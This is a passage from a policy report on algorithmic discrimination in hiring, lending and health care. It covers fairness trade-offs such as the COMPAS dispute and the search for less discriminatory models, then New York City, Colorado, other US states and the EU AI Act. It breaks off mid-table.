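The term p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and 0.43 for group B. So if PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, FPR has to differ. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar one for risk scores in 2016, with exceptions only where the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the prediction is perfect.

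By the formula, the tool in the example would have to cut group B's false-positive rate from 20% to 8.6% to make its recommendations equally reliable for both groups. It would then select 60 unqualified people from group B instead of 140, bringing the group's total to 300. The selection ratio would fall to 0.60, which fails the four-fifths rule. A tool that never made a mistake would also fail, because it would select the same numbers, 500 people from group A and 300 from group B.

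Both papers followed a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who faced no new charge, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were charged again, COMPAS had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

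Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a score meant much the same for either race. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants faced a new charge. Both sides' figures were correct. Overall, about 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants faced a new charge, and with rates that far apart, a score about equally reliable for both races could not also have equal error rates. A new charge may also be a poor measure of reoffending, since police do not patrol every neighbourhood equally. A later lawsuit over COMPAS in New York, which Chien and colleagues list among their 15 cases, did not involve this dispute. Prisoners complained that the scores ignored evidence of maturity and so hurt younger people's chances of parole.

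Lenders face a similar conflict. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) describes an audit of an online lender in which loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to others, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. This suggests that the lender's algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men. The lender could correct this by including race and sex in its risk model, but fair-lending law forbids that.

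For hiring software, the selection ratio has two advantages. Employment lawyers already use it, and an examiner can calculate it without knowing who was qualified. Error rates depend on a record of who did well, which may be biased. If managers undervalue group B, its true qualified share could be 50%, and the equal error rates in the table would hide the discrimination. Comparing error rates also requires testing more people. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to compare true-positive rates as to compare selection rates.

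An absolute limit on the selection ratio would rule out even a perfect tool, and Tutt's standard has no exception for this. An agency could instead follow the order of a Title VII case. If the ratio fell below 0.80, the company would have to prove that its scores predict good work, using a measure of good work that the agency had examined for bias. It would also have to look for a fairer model.

### Why a result may not transfer

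A drug's effect depends mostly on its chemistry and the patient's body. The effect can differ between groups. Women clear the sleeping pill zolpidem more slowly than men, for example, but they do so in every hospital, so one change to the recommended dose could address the difference. A hiring tool's selection ratio depends on the tool itself but also on the cut-off, the job and the applicants, and the vendor may not control any of those three.

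The cut-off score alone can determine whether a tool passes. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, but group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower.

| Share of group A that the employer passes | Share of group B that passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.74 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.65 |

The model is the same in each row. In practice, employers use the same scores differently. Some pymetrics clients split the "recommend" group to identify "highly recommend" candidates, and others sorted applicants into five tiers. A test of the vendor's standard cut-off would be weak evidence about an employer that interviewed only the top tier.

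The pymetrics selection ratio for Black applicants also varied by occupation. It was 0.94 in sales jobs, 0.81 in computing and mathematical jobs, and 0.65 in architecture and engineering, though only eight positions in that last group had enough data. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each position separately. They point out that a tool could recommend only men to be doctors and only women to be nurses and still select men and women at equal rates overall.

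Their advice is right about fairness, but the sample sizes above make it hard to follow. The 42,500 applicants in the earlier example are about as many as 18 average positions attract. If a company pools the positions, it has enough data to pass, but the pooled result may hide a job in which the tool does badly. If it tests each position alone, almost no tool could pass. An agency would probably have to accept pooled evidence before sale and monitor individual positions afterwards, starting with those that attract the most applicants.

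The product may also be hard to define. Because pymetrics trained models on each client's own staff, the data cover 555 models. No agency could require a test on thousands of applicants for each one. An agency could instead approve the vendor's method of building and testing models, much as the FDA clears a plan for future changes to a medical device.

A routine technical update can change whether a model passes a fairness test. Engineers often store a model's numbers with fewer digits so that it runs faster. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared fairness test results for the same models in different number formats, with a limit of five percentage points on the gap between groups. In one comparison, the verdict changed in 6 of the 17 tests whose margin of error included the limit and in none of the other 43. An agency could therefore let most such updates through if the original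 result was well clear of the limit. One exception was a model that predicts employment. Its gap between the sexes was 3.9 points, with a margin of error entirely below the limit, but in a compressed format it no longer met the statistical standard for showing that the gap was small enough.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Even if a company can justify a tool that has a low selection ratio, approval should depend on whether the company could have built a fairer one. Under Title VII, the plaintiff has to find that fairer alternative. An agency could instead require the company to look for one before selling the tool, when the company has the data and no one has been rejected yet.

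Some lenders already search for fairer models. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the target. Methods varied greatly between companies, and one participant complained that regulators offered "no concrete, crispy, guidance".

Searches for less discriminatory models can succeed because equally accurate models often select different people. A developer can produce such models by changing the random choices in training, such as which records to use. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained 5,000 models at a time on public data about incomes, employment and mortgages. The largest and smallest gaps in selection rates between groups often differed by about 20%, while the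 most and least accurate models usually differed by less than 5% in accuracy. They trained on samples of only 3,000 records and expect less variation with the much larger datasets that lenders use.

The same paper, whose latest version dates from May 2026, gives companies a rule for stopping. The developer trains one model after another and keeps the one with the smallest gap. After t models, the chance that the next one will beat it is at most:

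1 − [(t − 1)/0.05 + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

This limit holds with 95% confidence however long the search runs. Because a new model can't reduce the gap below zero, the expected gain from training one more is at most the chance of improvement multiplied by the current gap. Suppose the best gap so far is six percentage points. After 61 models, the chance is at most 11% and the expected gain is at most 0.67 points. After 501 models, the limits are 1.8% and 0.11 points. The developer stops when the gain is no longer worth the cost of training another model, and can show the calculation to a court or regulator.

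In the experiments, the real gains shrank much faster. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. The rule was cautious and usually had the developer train tens of models more than necessary. Training cost roughly $0.00004 per model, so expense would be a poor excuse for not searching, at least with small models like these.

A company that passes this test has shown only that repeating the same training process is unlikely to produce a fairer model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues for also searching across different types of model, using mortgage lending as its example. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, it describes earlier work that can determine whether a fairer model exists within the company's stated limits.

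There is no such guarantee for models in general. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves that finding a fairer rule that is at least as useful is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But it also shows that a developer with full information about the population can efficiently get as close as it likes to the least discriminatory rule. If the law ignores trivial improvements, the difficulty of finding the perfect model is a weak defence.

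They also weaken the claim that fairness must reduce accuracy. In the example with groups A and B, a rule could select all 800 qualified people plus 200 unqualified people from group B. It would select 500 people from each group, with a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 200 ÷ 1,200, or 17%. If usefulness is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, this rule scores 0.83, while the tool in the example scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever a tool scores below the best rule with no gap, some rule with no gap does at least as well as the tool. Real developers don't know in advance who is qualified, so the proof doesn't give them a way to find such a rule, but a company with a mediocre tool can't simply say that the gap is unavoidable.

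Outsiders may be able to check such claims without training large models. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that trains as few as seven small models to estimate the smallest gap in selection rates that a large one could achieve at each level of accuracy. The examiner needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, but not the model itself. If the contested model is far from the estimated limit, a better one probably exists. So far the researchers have tested the method only on synthetic data, and it measures fairness only by the gap in selection rates.

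If a company searches thousands of models for the one with the smallest measured gap between groups, that gap will be small partly by luck and will probably be larger among new applicants. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme case of a rule that selects everyone who did well in the old records and every new applicant. On paper it has perfect accuracy and no gap, but it is useless for screening new applicants. An agency should therefore test the chosen model on data that the company did not use to build or choose it.

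None of these methods tests whether the company chose the right target to predict. Laufer and colleagues deliberately assume that the company has already decided what to predict and which data to use. An agency that accepted a search certificate without examining the target could therefore have approved the cost-based hospital software.

### What a company can test before sale

Laufer and colleagues point out that accuracy is easiest to measure before a tool is sold, while gaps in selection rates between groups are easiest to measure once it is in use. Before sale, a developer can check the tool's predictions against past cases with known outcomes, although in hiring those cases include only people an employer chose to hire. Once the tool is in use, anyone with the records can calculate how many people it selected from each group, but nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

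| Question | Before sale | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score change if only the name or sex on a CV changes? | Yes, on test CVs | Yes, after each update |
| Do the scores predict good work? | On past employees | Only for people hired, months or years later |
| Is the target a fair measure? | Yes, by examining how employers recorded it | Yes, if new evidence of bias appears |
| What is the selection ratio? | An estimate for a stated cut-off and type of applicant | The real figure, where applicants state their group |
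| Could the company have built a fairer model? | Yes, by a documented search | Yes, by repeating the search with new data |
| Do recruiters widen or narrow the gap? | No | Yes |

An employer could fill the biggest gap in this evidence by hiring some applicants at random, regardless of their scores, and comparing their work. This would be the closest equivalent to a clinical trial, but few employers would take that risk to benefit a vendor.

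Before a hiring tool goes on sale, an agency could reasonably require the vendor to prove that the target is sound, that the scores predict it, that irrelevant changes to a CV don't change the scores, and that the vendor searched for a fairer model. At that stage, the agency could only estimate the selection ratio, which is the only thing Tutt's standard measures. The actual ratio comes from employers' records, so the agency would need the power to make employers, as well as the vendor, report their results.

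## What happened when US cities and states regulated biased algorithms directly?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish selection results for some of their hiring software. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 but repealed it two years later, before any company had to comply. California, Illinois and Texas have adopted their own rules. None of these laws requires a regulator's approval before a product is sold, so they provide evidence on only parts of the FDA model, mainly independent testing, publication and enforcement once a product is in use.

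### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

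The employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor cannot have helped build, sell or operate the tool, or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The city does not license auditors.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool accepts or rejects people, this is the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of everyone tested.

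The median rule can make a tool look fairer than it is in use. In the earlier bell-curve example, where one group's average score was a fifth of a standard deviation lower, the auditor would report a ratio of 0.85 for groups of equal size. If an employer set its cutoff so that only 5% of the higher-scoring group got interviews, the ratio of the groups' interview rates would be 0.65.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.70 has complied, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a Title VII case.

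Much hiring software falls outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that uses a CV-scoring tool needs an audit if it gives the score slightly more weight than an interview, but not if it weights them equally. Vendors have no duties under the law. Auditors need not examine age or disability, so an audit would not measure the disparity that the older applicants in the Workday case allege. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

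### Few audits, nearly all of them favourable

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants.

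The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, an uncertainty they call "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or might have hidden the report. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

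The posted audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. *Null Compliance* cites interviews from a companion study in which people who work in auditing said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories but took it down before the students began their search.

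Auditors have a commercial interest in saying that the market needs them, and the researchers admit that their data cannot prove selective publication. Honest audits could also look too favourable because the city lets employers pool data with other customers of the same vendor. A pooled ratio can hide disparities in individual jobs, as it did at pymetrics.

Still, employers have a reason to hide a bad result. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.70 could support a lawsuit that costs far more. The law doesn't protect employers from liability, even if they test honestly and publish the results.

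The FDA sees a drug company's disappointing results as well as its good ones. In New York City, the employer receives the audit, and the city keeps no central register of reports. If an employer dislikes its result and doesn't post it as required, there is little chance that anyone will notice.

The required arithmetic is simple, and the audit firm Eticas.ai has built software to do it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), a paper about that work, lists data reliability and the range of groups covered among the law's problems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different ratios for the same tool. Neither would have to check whether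 its scores predict good work or whether the vendor could have built a fairer version.

### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives two figures that explain why:

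- When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible.
- The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one breach. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential breaches.

Timko and Schmidt also report, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, that one helpline operator told a caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The 17 potential breaches concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The department's review therefore did not cover employers that had posted no audit, which are the most likely to be hiding something.

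The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff, track whether companies renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office, whose experts it had barely used. It declined to investigate why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding breaches that no one has complained about, or to investigate all of the potential breaches the Comptroller had identified. The department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources.

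The second reason is fair, but the first is circular, because a department that waits for complaints will see little evidence of anything. The documents that employers fail to post include the notices that should tell applicants about a tool. *Null Compliance* assumed that the department had no power to look for breaches on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it had this power and seldom used it.

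Enforcement may now improve. Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under President Biden, took charge of the department at the start of 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the mayor has since given the department more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. But it also names personalised pricing, hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions as priorities for the department, so investigators will have to divide their time between these and hiring tools.

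### Colorado's first law

Colorado's 2024 Act came closer to regulating discrimination itself. It covered software that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, including unintentional disparate impact.

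The Act set out the steps a careful firm would take. A developer would give its customers documents on the system's training data, limits and known risks. A deployer would run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial change. The assessment would describe the system's purpose, data and performance, and how the deployer had dealt with the risk of discrimination. Deployers that discovered discrimination had to report it to the state's attorney general. The law presumed that a company that followed these steps had used reasonable care, but the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

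An impact assessment under the Act was a much weaker check than FDA review. The company could write the assessment itself or pay someone else to, and had to share it with the attorney general only if asked. But the company would at least have had to consider whether its product might discriminate, and investigators would have had a record to examine.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but publicly objected that, unlike most discrimination law, it regulated the results of automated decisions regardless of intent. He overstated the difference, because Title VII has covered unintentional discrimination since *Griggs* in 1971. Businesses complained that the duty of care was vague and that the paperwork would heavily burden small firms.

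The Act was due to start on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they agreed only to move the date to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Act. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reports that xAI relied on the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. A court order the same month put enforcement on hold.

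The free-speech claim looks stronger for a chatbot's answers than for a score used to decide who gets a loan, because anti-discrimination law has long regulated lenders' decisions. The equal-protection claim was a more serious threat. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded software that a company used to widen its applicant pool to increase diversity. Critics could therefore argue that the state punished some racial disparities while permitting companies to pursue racial balance. The Office of Legal Counsel made a related argument about Title VII two months later.

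The legislature replaced the 2024 Act before any judge had decided these claims. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 Act had been law for two years by then but had not yet applied to any decision.

The long wait probably helped opponents of the Colorado Act. Companies had two years to estimate their compliance costs and lobby, while the people the Act would have protected did not know it would apply to them. Congress strengthened the FDA after poisonings and birth defects that everyone could see, but Colorado had no comparable scandal to keep legislators committed.

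### What replaced it

SB 26-189 drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. In their place, it gives rights to individuals. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets out what will happen when, for example, a Colorado woman applies for a job after 1 January 2027 and software materially influences the decision to reject her:

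1. Before using the software, the employer must tell her about it. A prominent notice near the application form is enough.
2. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language.
3. She can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.
4. She can have wrong facts corrected, though not scores, predictions or opinions.
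5. She can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, look at the underlying evidence, have the power to change the decision, and not simply defer to the software.

This would tell the woman that software had helped to reject her, removing one obstacle that most victims of biased software face. She still would not know how the software treated other women, because that would take a comparison between groups, which the Act does not require.

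Human review may also do little to correct bias that is visible only across many decisions. A reviewer who reads one file may spot a wrong date or a missing qualification, but cannot see that the software marks down women slightly more often than men. In the hospital study described at the start, doctors who could override the algorithm barely changed the share of Black patients enrolled. Colorado's reviewers may have more training and clearer authority than those doctors had. But an employer that rejects thousands of applicants may still argue that reviewing each rejection is not commercially reasonable.

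Supporters of the new law see it as a correction. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says it moves the focus from the technology to the outcomes that AI systems produce. EPIC says that legislators removed important safety and testing requirements and exempted many of the organisations most likely to use such software. EPIC's account is stronger on preventing discrimination, because the 2024 Act addressed outcomes across groups, while the replacement mostly governs what a company tells one person after one decision.

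But the replacement helps people who sue more than its critics acknowledge. It states that both developers and deployers may be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide liability by relative fault. That should help plaintiffs like Derek Mobley, who has spent years arguing that a vendor counts as an employer's agent. A developer is liable only if the customer used the product as the developer intended or advertised. The Act also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination, so a vendor can't pass the whole risk to its customers.

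Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years. These may include version numbers and change logs, which could identify the model that rejected an applicant. But the Act does not expressly require a company to keep the old model itself, so the applicant's expert might know that version 4.2 rejected her and have no copy to test.

The Act has wide exemptions. Insurers that comply with an earlier Colorado law on algorithms count as compliant. The Act also exempts medical devices under FDA oversight and, except in employment decisions, most hospitals and their contractors. Hospitals only have to tell patients in general terms that they use advanced technology, but must disclose more when software decides who gets financial help. A Black patient passed over by the cost-based hospital software would have no right under the Act to an explanation or a review.

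Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030 he must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before he sues, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. That part-time post would cover automated decisions about work, housing, education, credit and public benefits in a state of about six million people. From January 2028 the attorney general must report the number of cases and warnings each year, so outsiders will be able to see how much he has done.

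### The unfinished rules

The attorney general, Phil Weiser, must issue rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. His office proposed a first draft on 11 August 2026. The draft offered a low and a high threshold for how much software must influence a decision to be covered, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. As with New York's definition, a high threshold would let companies avoid the duties by describing their software as one minor factor among many.

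A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. At the hearing, technology firms, banks and other businesses complained about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or a period without enforcement. It also asks for a published estimate of the costs and a narrower presumption about when software has influenced a decision.

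Weiser's office has replied that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw correctly objects that this promise does not bind the office or define those words. The promise is also worrying for applicants, because biased software seldom involves an intentional violation. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

The start date is still somewhat uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI's lawsuit was still open in October and could disrupt the January deadline. However, the suit challenged the 2024 Act, and most of the provisions it challenged are gone. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), published six weeks later, treats 1 January as the real start of compliance.

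### California, Illinois and Texas

Other states have mostly added to existing laws. The table separates laws that extend an existing ban on discrimination from those that create new duties.

| Law | Old law or new duties | Who can enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | New duties: audit, publication, notice | The city | In force since July 2023 |
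| Colorado, SB 26-189 | New duties: notice, explanation, human review; also clarifies who is liable under old law | Attorney general for the new duties, individuals under old law | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California, civil-rights rules | Extend old employment law | State civil-rights agency and individuals | In force since October 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | New duties: notice, access, a right to opt out in some cases | Privacy agency and attorney general | Duties on automated decisions start 1 January 2027 |
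| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | Extends old law and adds a duty of notice | State human-rights agency and individuals | In force since January 2026 |
| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | New ban, limited to intentional discrimination | Attorney general | In force since January 2026 |

California's Civil Rights Council revised its employment rules to state that the existing ban on discrimination covers automated decisions. The rules apply to employers with five or more staff and treat a firm that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent. Judge Lin had to work out much the same principle herself in the Workday case. Employers must keep data from their automated systems for four years, compared with one year under federal rules.

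The most useful part of California's rules lets a court consider whether an employer being sued tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that tests its software, finds a ratio of 0.70 and fixes the cause can cite that in its defence. In New York, an employer that publishes the same ratio gets no legal benefit from doing so. California's approach gives employers a better reason to look for problems, but it doesn't make them publish anything, and an applicant would still have to sue to see the results.

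California regulators were scrutinizing hiring tools more closely by July 2026, after reports of racial bias, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). The state's separate privacy rules apply beyond employment, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that they cover only businesses that meet the privacy law's thresholds, so many smaller employers are not covered.

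Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024. Since January 2026, the Act has barred employers from using AI in a way that "has the effect" of discriminating in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Employers must also tell staff and applicants when they use AI for these purposes. A rejected applicant can complain to the state's human-rights department and then go to court. Because the Act covers discriminatory effects, she has a claim under state law even if federal agencies succeed in limiting Title VII to hidden intent.

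Connecticut has taken a smaller step in the same direction. Mills reports that, since October 2026, the state's law has made explicit that a company cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that an automated system made the decision.

The Texas law began as a bill much like Colorado's, but legislators cut most of it before passing it in 2025. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under it a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. A program written to reject older applicants, like iTutorGroup's, would violate the law. The hospital's cost model and Amazon's recruiting tool almost certainly would not, because nobody intended them to discriminate. Intentional discrimination by employers was already illegal, so the law mainly adds penalties of up to $200,000 per violation and a clear way to hold developers liable.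 As in Colorado, only the attorney general can sue, after allowing 60 days to fix the violation.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general objected, including Colorado's, though Governor Polis supported the ban. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

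President Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 Act, on the ground that avoiding a disparate impact might force a model to produce false results. That concern applies better to a chatbot's factual answers than to a hiring score, which has no true value until the developer decides what the score should predict.

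To override a state law, the administration needs an Act of Congress or a court ruling that the law breaches the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) reported that a federal bill to override state AI laws was stuck in committee in June 2026. Mills wrote in October that the country still had no federal AI law. New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes states and cities as finding their own way without national legislation.

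Even so, federal pressure has had an effect in Colorado. The state replaced its Act within weeks of the Justice Department's move against it. Businesses and the governor had wanted changes long before that, so it is impossible to say how much the lawsuit added.

The form of a state law affects its chances of surviving a federal override. The ban on state AI regulation that the House passed in 2025 exempted generally applicable laws that treat AI like any other method. Under that exemption, New York's audit requirement and Colorado's notice requirements would probably be blocked, because they apply only to software. California's civil-rights rules would be safer, because they interpret a statute that also covers interviews and written exams. Illinois's amendment is somewhere in between, because it names AI but is part of a general ban on discrimination.

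Trump's April 2025 order on disparate impact also targets state versions of the doctrine, so the federal government could challenge older civil-rights laws. But Title VII preserves state employment laws unless they require or permit something Title VII forbids. To defeat the Illinois or California rules, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that holding employers responsible for unintentional discrimination is unlawful in itself, which is a much harder case than the one it brought against Colorado.

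## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom divide the work?

American states have either applied existing discrimination law to software or written new rules for it. The European Union has done both. Its equality directives forbid discrimination at work and in several other fields, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The AI Act of 2024 adds product rules for companies that sell software for hiring, credit and public benefits. Britain had left the EU by then, so it relies on the Equality Act 2010, data-protection law and regulators that already existed.

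The difference between the EU and the UK has had little practical effect so far. The EU has postponed its rules for hiring software until December 2027, so a vendor in Paris currently has few more duties to meet before selling its product than one in London.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act sorts software mainly by its use. It bans a few uses, including inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A longer list, Annex III, names high-risk uses that are legal under certain conditions, including filtering job applications, deciding on promotion or dismissal, scoring people's creditworthiness, and helping a public authority decide who gets benefits or health services.

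A developer (a "provider" in the Act) can avoid the high-risk rules if its tool does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a standard format. The exception does not cover software that profiles people, so a tool that ranks applicants could not use it. A developer that claims the exception must write down its reasons and register the product.

The list does not mention tenant screening by private landlords, although a tenant score might count as a credit score. It would probably cover the cost-based hospital software if a public health service used it to ration care, but not necessarily if a private hospital did. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out simple rules that people wrote by hand, so iTutorGroup's automatic rejection of older applicants would probably fall outside it.

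### What a developer must do before selling

A company that wanted to sell a CV-screening tool would go through these steps:

1. **Examine the data.** Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. It must also record its assumptions about what the data measure.
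2. **Test the tool.** The company sets measures and thresholds in advance and tests the tool against them. Its technical file must cover accuracy for particular groups and possible discriminatory effects.
3. **Assess conformity.** Someone checks the file and the company's quality controls against the Act.
4. **Declare and register.** The company signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that also appears on toys and electrical goods, and enters the tool in an EU database that the public can search.
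5. **Monitor the tool in use.** The company keeps the file for ten years and reports serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A breach of laws protecting fundamental rights counts as one, so discrimination can be reportable.

The duty to record assumptions would have come closer than any American rule to exposing the flaw in the hospital software. Its makers would have had to write that they used spending as a measure of medical need, and an examiner who read the file could have challenged that assumption. But nothing would have forced the makers to notice the mistake themselves.

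The Act also sets no limit on the gap between groups. The FDA's draft oximeter test sets a limit of 1.5 percentage points at higher oxygen levels, and Tutt's standard for hiring tools also sets a limit. Under the AI Act, developers choose their own thresholds, so a lenient developer could pass a tool that a strict one would reject.

### Who performs the assessment

For hiring, credit and benefits software, the developer performs the conformity assessment in step 3, and nobody outside the company has to read the file before the product goes on sale. This is the main difference from the FDA, whose staff decide even on devices that take the lighter 510(k) route. The only Annex III systems that can need an outside assessor are biometric ones such as face recognition, and their developers can usually avoid one by following official standards in full.

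The EU borrowed this method from its product-safety law, in which manufacturers vouch for many goods themselves and authorities check them once they are on the market. National market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file and the training data, order corrections and take a product off the market. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the lower figure is the limit for smaller companies.

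The system depends heavily on standards, because a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "sufficiently representative" into something an engineer can test. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one harmonised standard so far, on quality management, and it does not specify how large a disparity is acceptable.

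Deployers have lighter duties than developers. An employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, tell applicants that it is in use and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, but most private employers do not have to.

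The authority that supervises an AI product can depend on who built the underlying model. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would supervise a CV tool that a company built on its own large language model, but a national authority would supervise a start-up's rival tool built on the same model.

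### Later dates and an exemption for older software

In November 2025, less than nine months before the high-risk rules were to start, the European Commission proposed delaying them (Euronews, 2025). The delay became law in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation cites the lack of standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

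| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
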